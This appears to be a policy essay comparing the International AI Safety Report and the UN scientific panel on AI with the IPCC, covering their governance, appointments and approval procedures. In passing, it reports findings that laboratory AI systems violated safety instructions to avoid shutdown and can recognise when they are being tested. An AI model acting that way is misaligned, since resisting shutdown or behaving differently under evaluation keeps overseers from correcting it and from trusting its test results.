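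Under the rules, the full report was due in the last quarter of 2024. It came out about a month late, in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. About 100 experts had contributed. The British government published the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish as well as English. The report described a range of expert opinion on the most contentious subject, that humans could lose control of AI. Some experts thought the scenario implausible, while others feared human extinction.

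By autumn the team had concluded that AI was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). It therefore began issuing Key Updates, the first two of them six weeks apart. The second covered companies' frameworks for managing risk. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, but it was unclear how well the frameworks worked in practice. The IPCC could hardly publish two special reports that close together, because each needs its own approved outline and approval session.

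Planning for the second full report began in February 2025, and the report appeared a year later, shortly before a summit in Delhi. More than 30 people wrote it, and 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations reviewed it. The OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, supplied research on scenarios so that the report could be more specific about what might happen by 2030. In these scenarios, AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. The scenarios show how wide the uncertainty is, but not which experts hold which view. The contents page of the 2026 edition no longer lists a section of differing views.

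The range of opinion also depends on whom the chair appoints. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, have both warned that AI could threaten human survival. But the 2026 contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who have often criticised such warnings.

### What governments do when they back the report

Press releases describe the report as "backed" by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In practice, a government backs it by nominating a panel member. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listing the members, updated in July 2025, they will share and promote the findings in their own countries. This is the closest the arrangement comes to imposing a duty, but it applies to individual experts rather than their governments and carries no penalty for neglect.

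Some governments also introduce the report to readers. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page presents the second edition to Australians and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. Ministers from Britain and from the country hosting the next summit have written forewords. In his 2026 foreword, India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety with inclusion and with fair access to data and computing power. A foreword lets a government add its own emphasis to the report without changing the findings.

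The United States had a panel member for the interim report, and the July 2025 list still included one, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition has no American nominee, but it has nominees from all 29 other countries on the July list, including China.

Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the United States had declined to support the report. He said it had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The rules do not provide for signing, so he may have meant that the American government refused to be listed among the nominating countries. The Department of Commerce did not answer the journalist's questions, so it is unclear whether the administration disliked the findings or was avoiding international bodies in general. The administration had ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other organisations the month before.

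As far as anyone outside the process can tell, the American refusal did not delay or change the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all large American developers or their subsidiaries, were among the companies that reviewed the draft. Many of the writers and advisers also work at American universities. The report did lose the endorsement of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and perhaps some influence on American policy.

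The documented uses of the report are mostly in summit discussions and other people's proposals. For example, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty requiring strict oversight of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They cite the 2025 edition for the capabilities that might let an AI system escape human control and for the weaknesses of current safety tests. Their introduction notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and that "some believe" it could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Their abstract attributes the same phrase to "leading experts" and leaves out the disagreement. Advocates can leave out the disagreement when citing any assessment, but a government that opposes the treaty can reply that it never agreed to the original sentence.

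No government has yet had to make that reply in a negotiation like those of the UNFCCC, because there is no comparable AI treaty whose parties need agreed numbers. So it is too early to say how much the lack of formal commitment matters. The Dutch Urgenda ruling is somewhat encouraging because the court relied on an unapproved IPCC chapter, though governments had already cited that chapter in a treaty decision.

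### Britain's part in the report

Several writers treat the report as a British government publication. Ali calls the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, and Scholefield and colleagues name Britain's AI Safety Institute as its publisher. They have some reason to, since the Crown owned the copyright and the government's website hosted the text.

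In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The UK government overstated this independence in 2025 when it said that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". The rules exclude a veto, but governments and industry did have input. Bengio thanked the panel, which includes government officials, for shaping the scope and for comments that had strengthened the interim report, and industry leaders reviewed the draft of the full report.

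British officials also have more opportunities than other governments' officials to influence the text. They advise the chair on whom to appoint, pass on the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. There is no evidence that they have abused this position, but outsiders could not easily find out if they had. The rules require openness about sources and contributors' interests, but not publication of the drafts, the comments or the writers' replies. The IPCC publishes all of these, which is how researchers traced changes to particular governments. Publishing them for the AI report would take little effort and would also protect Britain from unfounded suspicion.

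The British government promised to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home. The secretariat was still in the AI Security Institute in February 2026, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from Bengio's office.

### A narrower scope

All the editions concentrate on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots that also write computer code. They mostly leave out narrower systems, even harmful ones. The interim report covered many subjects, including bias, privacy, copyright, damage to the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries' access to AI. The second edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It keeps cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of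 control and effects on jobs, but drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

This goes against what Ireland's panel member asked for in 2024, and it may make the report less useful to countries whose main worry is being left out of the AI economy. Bengio and colleagues reply that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other assessments can cover the rest. They mention the UN AI panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

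The reply is reasonable as long as the other assessments are good. Bengio consulted widely, but as chair he had the authority to make the change without governments' consent. At the IPCC, dropping a subject like this would have meant negotiating a new outline with all the member governments.

### Preprints and company evidence

The rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves so fast. They require "high-quality sources" but include no criteria for recognising them. The IPCC also uses grey literature, and after the Himalayan glacier error it gave its authors a list of questions to ask about such sources. Bengio's rules contain nothing similar, though he promised in 2024 that the next report would sometimes be more explicit about how convincing a study's methods were.

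AI researchers often publish preprints months before a journal or conference reviews them, and many never submit them for review. An assessment limited to reviewed work would leave out much of the evidence on the newest systems. Including unreviewed work is difficult because the writers have to judge its quality themselves, often within weeks.

Many of these sources come from the companies whose products the report assesses. In the interim report's reference list, an asterisk marks company documents and preprints written mainly by company staff. At least 21 of 84 consecutive references have an asterisk. Peer-reviewed papers by company staff don't have one, so the industry produced more of the evidence than the asterisks indicate.

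Some findings in the 2026 edition depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. One of the seven key developments it lists since 2025 is that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in cyberattacks, and the evidence is security analyses by AI companies. Another is that several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In both cases, companies could have withheld embarrassing findings. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. The 2026 edition also warns that some models can tell when they are being tested, so even honest test results may miss dangerous capabilities.

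The companies that reviewed the 2026 draft could correct mistakes about their own systems, but might also have pressed for gentler wording. The writers could refuse, but the comments were not published, so readers cannot check whether any company tried or succeeded. The reviewers did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so they represented only part of the industry.

### Errors and corrections

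No mistake in the report has caused a dispute like the one over Himalayan glaciers. The writers may have been careful, but it may also be that few people have checked the report as closely as the Dutch auditors checked the IPCC's. The rules have no procedure for reporting or correcting errors. The update log for the 2025 edition lists no corrections to the text, only the addition of the translated summaries.

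In February 2026 Bengio's office reissued its press release two days after the first version, adding a link and another quotation, apparently the one from India's minister, but not correcting any finding. The release differs from the report in one respect. It says AI systems can complete some programming tasks that would take a person "multiple hours", while the report's list of key developments gives about half an hour for tasks that AI agents can complete reliably. Both statements can be true, because agents sometimes succeed at longer tasks, but a minister who read only the press release would see the more impressive figure without learning that the lower one is for reliable completion.

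## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations decided to set up a scientific panel on AI to serve all of them, as part of a set of commitments on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. The compact also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy. Governments left the panel's composition and powers to a later resolution, 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025.

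### How the drafts changed

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation. They consulted governments in January and February 2025, set out the main points in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and issued a first complete text, the "zero draft", on 19 March. Under this draft, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would have named an Expert Committee of 20 people, and the Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40.

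By 12 May, delegates were on their fifth reading of this draft, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Three days later, the two countries proposed a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains that a separate committee of 20 would have chosen the members. Governments would have nominated and elected half the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

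The second revision, of 4 June, removed the committee. Under the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the Secretary-General would recommend a closed list of 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them. CADE noted in *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that this text gave fewer details of the panel and the Dialogue than earlier drafts. Two weeks later, the campaign group Global Partners Digital reported "serious concerns" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) about whether the two bodies would be transparent and respect human rights. Later drafts kept this method of appointment but changed many other terms.

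| Term | Second revision | Third revision | Fourth revision | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them | Candidates must disclose them | Same | Same |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Governments' nominations | "Due consideration", as for other nominations | Same | No mention | "Due consideration" |
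| Discussions with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Same | Same |
| What the Dialogues lead to | A chapter on AI in the compact's review | A resolution on AI governance | A declaration of common understandings | Consultations to agree on common understandings |
| The panel's future | The compact's review will cover it | The Assembly may decide whether it continues | Same | Same |

Governments gave up the power to elect members one by one but kept a privileged route for their own nominees. They also turned a general review of the panel into one that could decide whether it continues, and they weakened the link between its findings and any negotiated text. Governments have less reason to control the wording of a panel's findings when those findings feed into informal "common understandings" instead of a treaty.

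The third revision of the United Nations text also added "balanced geographic representation", a paragraph on capacity-building (helping countries acquire skills and computing power) and a clause on open-source software. These additions match what developing countries said they wanted. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on capacity-building and meaningful participation. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, and neither mentions government approval of reports.

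The drafts do not identify which delegations sought each change. If there was a bargain, it seems to have given developing countries commitments on capacity and representation, and European countries a panel whose text no government edits. The fourth revision omitted governments' nominations altogether, which suggests that some delegations wanted stronger protection for the panel's independence and that others objected.

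At least one proposal for the panel included something like an approval session. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an Advisory Council that could amend a report's wording and approve the final version, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. A disputed sentence would have stayed unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, whereas at the IPCC a single persistent objection can in practice be enough to remove one. None of the drafts from June onwards gave governments the power to amend and approve reports.

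### The terms, and what they leave out

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity and not as representatives of governments or employers. The Secretary-General invites applications based on published criteria and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

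The panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may add briefs on particular themes. The zero draft, on which the business federation ICC (2025) commented, would also have had the panel identify "model biases", a task closer to testing companies' products than to reviewing papers. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work.

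The resolution contains no rules of procedure. It sets no quorum or voting rule and no process for recording dissent, consulting outside reviewers on a draft or correcting errors. It requires donors' contributions to be made public, but not members' conflicts of interest. It also does not specify who approves the reports.

The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". That statement is not binding, but the resolution gives governments no power to approve the text. A government that wanted this power would have to persuade the Assembly to create it, so the omission favours the scientists.

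The lack of other rules is less helpful to them. When the Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The panel's first report, five months later, described its meetings but included no such rules. The IPCC's equivalent rules are public.

### Forty names and one vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026).

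On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates to the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States had let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, but it now asked for a recorded vote, and its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Seventy-two of the Assembly's 193 members neither voted nor abstained.

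Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate linked him to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the delegate's warning about a possible conflict of interest. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and chairs the country's national commission on AI ethics. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the other 39 people. Voting this way makes it harder for governments to reject individual scientists they dislike, but it also leaves them no good way to examine a doubtful appointment.

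The panel's members come from 37 countries. Only two are listed solely under the United States, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that six people listed under other countries, including the members from Iran, Senegal, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, also hold posts at American universities. The limit of two members per nationality therefore spreads membership more evenly across nationalities than across research environments. Hughes found a similar concentration among the authors who draft IPCC summaries.

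Several members work for companies whose products the panel assesses. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory. Company employees on the UN panel help decide what its report contains, whereas companies only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report.

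There are good reasons to include company employees on the panel, since much of the evidence on the newest systems comes from inside companies. They are a small minority, and all members, as UN "experts on mission", promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But disclosing conflicts of interest does not by itself settle what a Meta employee should do when the panel discusses the risks of open models, which Meta has published. The resolution does not require members to withdraw from such discussions.

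### Agreement among forty people

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel met in person in Madrid in April, as a photograph on its United Nations home page shows, and held more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

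She also said that in agreeing on the text, the forty scientists, who came from different backgrounds, "don't drift toward the most alarming claim" but build towards the centre. The most contested findings, she said, needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

The report's disclaimer sets a lower standard of agreement. It claims a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". If the disclaimer is accurate, some members do not support some sentences in the report, and readers cannot tell which ones. By contrast, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report had a page for differing views, and the IPCC can record a government's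 dissent in a footnote.

A common complaint about the IPCC is that consensus produces cautious text. By Ressa's description, the UN panel's forty scientists also agreed on only a minimum, with no diplomats in the room. Some of the caution in IPCC summaries may therefore come from the need to agree, whether or not governments take part. But Ressa was presenting the report to the press, where calling it a minimum made its warnings sound stronger.

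She said that differences between nations were not the hardest part, because members from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. That is encouraging if it holds, but the members had not yet had to write anything that assigned duties or blame to particular countries.

Bengio cited the IPCC to explain the panel's design. An AFP reporter, who thought the IPCC had failed by only explaining the science, asked whether the panel would fail in the same way. He answered that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to separate science cleanly from policy, which governments would discuss at the Dialogue.

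### What the report found

The report covers AI capabilities, uses in health, farming and education, the economy, security, human rights, child safety and governance. At the launch, Ressa summarised it in three headlines: progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and nobody can guarantee control.

On capabilities, the panel cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, on which the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. On concentration, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15%, and private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. On control, the panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down,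 and that some can recognise when they are being tested.

Three of the report's eight main findings are about who builds AI and who is left out. According to the report, AI tools serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages well. One machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". China's delegate had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The second International AI Safety Report had dropped most of these subjects, so the UN report fills a gap. Whether the members chose the emphasis themselves or followed their mandate, developing countries got an assessment much closer to their concerns.

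The report presents conflicting evidence on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects workers, though differences in the studies' timing and methods might also explain it. Bengio said at the launch that labour studies take one or two years, so they lag behind the technology.

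The authors list seven areas where they cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on whole economies, its harm to the environment and the help it might give people who want to make biological weapons. They also stress an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late.

These passages are candid, but the executive summary does not grade individual findings. It says that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and, earlier on the same page, that AI "may have reduced workloads" for researchers who screen papers. Ministers therefore read the same word for a feared disaster and a measured saving. An IPCC author would have to attach a confidence rating to each finding or explain why none applied.

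### Where a second reader would have helped

The panel presents the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. Its account of the drafting mentions only the members' own meetings, and the references show signs of haste. Several of the 386 entries appear twice, and two neighbouring entries on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. None of this undermines a main finding, and the IPCC's 2007 chapters had wrong references too. But the IPCC now has a protocol for dealing with reported errors, and the resolution that set up the UN panel does not provide one.

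The report is also not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. A government that finds the same point in both reports should therefore not count it as two separate confirmations.

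Some passages come close to policy advice. The panel writes that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by the Secretary-General, "may help" pay for capacity in poorer countries. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI companies, governments and scientists, and it assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale. Readers who share the American view that the UN has overreached will see a UN panel recommending more work for the UN.

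In an IPCC approval session, a delegate could have objected that such sentences prescribe policy, and the authors would probably have had to rewrite them. The UN panel has nobody outside its membership to raise such objections. At the launch, Ressa said the panel did not prescribe policy "by design", then said it was urgent to shift from moderating individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them.

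### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI summit. Governments received the preliminary report five days earlier, which left little time to study its 386 references but also meant that no delegation could delay publication.

The resolution gives the Dialogue a more modest role than Ressa implied when telling reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The Dialogue lasts at most two days, and its formal product is a co-chairs' summary that governments do not negotiate. Delegates could praise, ignore or dispute the panel's findings, but nobody asked them to accept any sentence. The Dialogue therefore avoids quarrels like the one in Katowice over "welcoming" an IPCC report, but it produces no agreed text that a negotiator could cite against another government.

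Governments had already questioned the co-chairs at a meeting with the Assembly on 19 June. According to Bengio, many asked about the AI divide, the concentration of power, and sovereignty, meaning how countries can keep some control over systems that others build. He saw no simple solution that any country could carry out alone. Developing countries had raised the same concerns in the negotiation, and by his account governments raised them at the meeting with little prompting from the report, which was not yet public.

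In Geneva the Secretary-General, António Guterres, hoped governments would act on the findings. "We can no longer say we did not know," he had said at the launch. The IPCC's experience gives some reason to doubt that they will. Governments that approved its summaries line by line still disputed them afterwards, and a government that never approved the UN panel's report can dismiss it without contradicting itself.

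### How governments can still apply pressure

Governments do not edit the panel's reports, but they control much of what the panel needs to write them.

The Assembly will choose the next members when the current terms end on 11 February 2029. A majority can appoint the list, so a few hostile states cannot block it the way they can block decisions under the IPCC's consensus rule. A large majority could still favour candidates who suit it, and the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominees. Members who want a second term, if the Assembly allows one, have a reason to avoid offending the governments that would vote on it.

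Money is a more immediate constraint. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. Those resources are unreliable because governments do not always pay their UN dues in full or on time. Guterres opened the panel's launch by explaining a new budget rule meant to ease the problem. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, and states that it could not have done its work without its donors. A donor that disliked a finding could decline to give again. Reliance on voluntary contributions has also left the IPCC short of money, but the IPCC has nearly forty years of history and the backing of many more governments.

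The secretariat could influence the text less visibly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for digital technologies, coordinates the secretariat, and nine staff from UN agencies and departments acted as rapporteurs. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. To protect the panel's independence, these three report to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The arrangement is sensible, and the FAQ also states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But outsiders cannot check how well the arrangement works unless the panel publishes its drafts and comments, as the IPCC does.

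Governments can also shape the panel's agenda. The panel says it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to take on tasks that member states set. It plans briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI regulation. If governments request many briefs on uncontroversial subjects, the panel's 40 part-time members will have less time for other work. The panel already cannot assess military AI, which includes some of the uses that governments guard most closely.

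Governments' strongest means of influencing the panel is the decision on whether to renew it. The Assembly may make that decision when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution does not settle what happens if governments fail to decide. At the IPCC, the lack of a decision on dates has helped the countries that want to wait. Opponents of the UN panel could also try to block a decision, though its supporters could argue that the mandate continues until the Assembly ends it.

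The panel's next annual report is due before then. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* web page, it will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members will write it for governments that may vote on the panel's future a few months later.

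## Which parts of the IPCC model would suit AI assessment

Governments cannot edit the text of either existing international AI assessment. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have published plans for an "IPCC for AI", and they disagree about whether governments should approve its text.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would establish a scientific position on the most advanced systems. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Bengio, who took on the British-commissioned report a few months later. They wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers who act on their states' interests. They mentioned line-by-line approval only in a footnote, as an option "if legitimacy is the primary concern".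 They warned in another that states would nominate the experts, as they do at the IPCC, but that AI has no discipline as robust as climate science to resist political interests. They doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus, and thought less formal advisory panels might keep up with the technology better.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* after the Bletchley summit. The institute feared that an IPCC for AI might end up deciding which AI models companies could sell, and repeated the complaint that IPCC reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty.

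The most detailed plan is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which drew on an expert workshop. It argues that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once, so it recommends two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and governments would write it with scientists, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent academics would produce the other, on advanced AI only, at least once a year. They would control its text, and governments might do no more than endorse the list of questions.

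Pouget and colleagues advised against a scientist-led process at the UN, warning that it could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN chose something close to that, since scientists alone write its panel's broad yearly report. The concern about dilution is partly borne out, because the panel's first report divides its space among loss of control, language coverage and much else. The concern about legitimacy is harder to judge. The United States voted against the panel's membership because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate, and a right to edit the text would not have answered that objection.

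*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes giving the task to researchers. NeurIPS is the largest AI conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani suggested a standing working group, public debates, and surveys of researchers before and after the debates. Governments would have no formal role. He nevertheless admired the IPCC's arrangement, which he described as one where governments edit the summary line by line and scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus. His description overstates the scientists' power, because the veto does not cover deletions.

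In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss how to estimate the probability and scale of harm from AI. The 22 experts at their workshop saw the appeal of a body that compares independently built models and communicates one overall view, as the IPCC does. But they thought consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and they expected similar pressure from AI companies and their host states. They left open how to protect such a body from this pressure without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

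The workshop's participants thought the IPCC's reports had understated the pace of climate change, while the Competitive Enterprise Institute relayed the charge that they were too pessimistic. No comparison of drafts with approved summaries has shown which way approval pushes the findings overall, so neither side can cite the IPCC's record as proof.

### What approval could add

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so their governments would have to act on most findings about advanced AI. If their delegates had agreed to a sentence about a dangerous capability, the two governments would find it harder to dispute later. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) observes that governments usually don't question approved summaries in the UNFCCC. The quarrel over the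 1.5°C report was an exception.

Ownership of the findings would benefit states most if they were negotiating a treaty on AI. Many of the proposed treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The parties would have to agree on that number and keep lowering it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Under one proposal, they would meet every year to do so. They could agree on the number more easily if they had already approved the evidence behind it. No such negotiation is currently under way, so approval would give states ownership of findings that no treaty yet uses.

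An approval process also cannot give a government a sense of ownership if that government does not take part. The United States is leaving the IPCC too, so a right to edit the International AI Safety Report would probably not have won over the current administration, though it might appeal to a later one.

Countries without an AI industry have a different reason to want approval. Pouget and colleagues point out that low-income countries, and also powers such as China and France, worry about missing the economic benefits of AI. Under a consensus procedure, any of them can hold up a text that ignores this concern. Judging by the IPCC, few would use that power. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, estimate that around 40 of 195 governments take an active part in its approvals. The developing countries among them include Brazil,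 China, India and Saudi Arabia, which can afford large delegations. A small state may gain more from commenting on drafts, which its officials can do from home.

Delegates could also make the text clearer. A delegate who had to brief a minister would probably have questioned the UN panel's loose use of "may", though a written comment could have raised the same point.

A scenario that Buck and colleagues wrote about climate reports suggests a further reason. In it, people come to trust AI-written summaries of research, and groups with an agenda publish rival "shadow versions" of the IPCC's reports from the same literature. The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast. But if something like it happens, anyone will be able to produce a plausible summary of AI research in minutes. An official summary would then stand out mainly because governments had agreed to it, since software can't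 agree on their behalf.

### What approval could cost

Under consensus, the states with the most to lose from a finding could block it. For climate change these are often the oil exporters. For advanced AI they would be the few states that host the leading developers and whose agreement matters most. These states might play down some risks, but a government might also prefer an alarming sentence about what AI can do if the sentence justified its own spending or its restrictions on a rival. The authors could refuse wording that the evidence did not support, but they would have to do so repeatedly.

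Governments are also subjects of the research, because they use AI in policing, intelligence and war. Delegates would have a conflict of interest over a passage on surveillance by their own police, as negotiators in Berlin had over the Kyoto Protocol. The General Assembly avoided part of this problem by excluding military AI from its panel's work, but that meant governments ruled out findings on the subject in advance.

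Authors of an AI assessment would have less research to rely on than IPCC authors do. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposed computing thresholds for identifying models that need international oversight, and these range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. An IPCC author can reject an amendment by pointing to the underlying chapter. But if the chapter reports several incompatible views, a delegate can choose the most convenient one and correctly claim that the text supports it.

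Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. He thinks AI researchers can find common ground on methods, such as judging an openly released model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks researchers will never agree, but it has little bearing on what happens when governments join them. Bommasani also concedes that the search for consensus can push extreme possibilities out of a report, and that AI experts disagree most about these possibilities.

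Companies keep part of the evidence secret, and some governments see more of it than others. British and American institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that only the host country's institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests. In an approval session, a delegate from a host country could therefore object to a finding based on results that neither the authors nor the other delegations had seen. The authors would have to give way or defend the finding without knowing the evidence against it.

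Trusted intermediaries could reduce the problem by collecting companies' data, removing what is sensitive and publishing the rest. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe mentioned NASA's aviation reporting system as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. This would help any assessment, whether or not governments approve it.

### How far AI moves while governments approve a text

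The IPCC's sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Working Group III, which covers mitigation, stopped accepting new studies on 11 October 2021, and governments approved its summary on 4 April 2022, nearly six months later. They approved the Synthesis Report, which reuses the Working Groups' findings, in March 2023. By then the newest evidence on mitigation was about 17 months old.

In its July 2026 report, the UN panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table gives this growth factor for three spans from the IPCC's calendar.

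| Span | Months | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last studies accepted to approved summary, Working Group III | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Last studies accepted by Working Group III to Synthesis Report | 17 | 5.4 times | 19 times |
| Writing time of the seventh cycle's authors | About 36 | 35 times | 512 times |

The last row is not a forecast, because the trend may not hold for three years. The second row is close to what has already happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Ministers reading a synthesis of AI research with the IPCC's delay would have learned that the best systems failed more than nine questions in ten at about the time those systems were answering almost half correctly.

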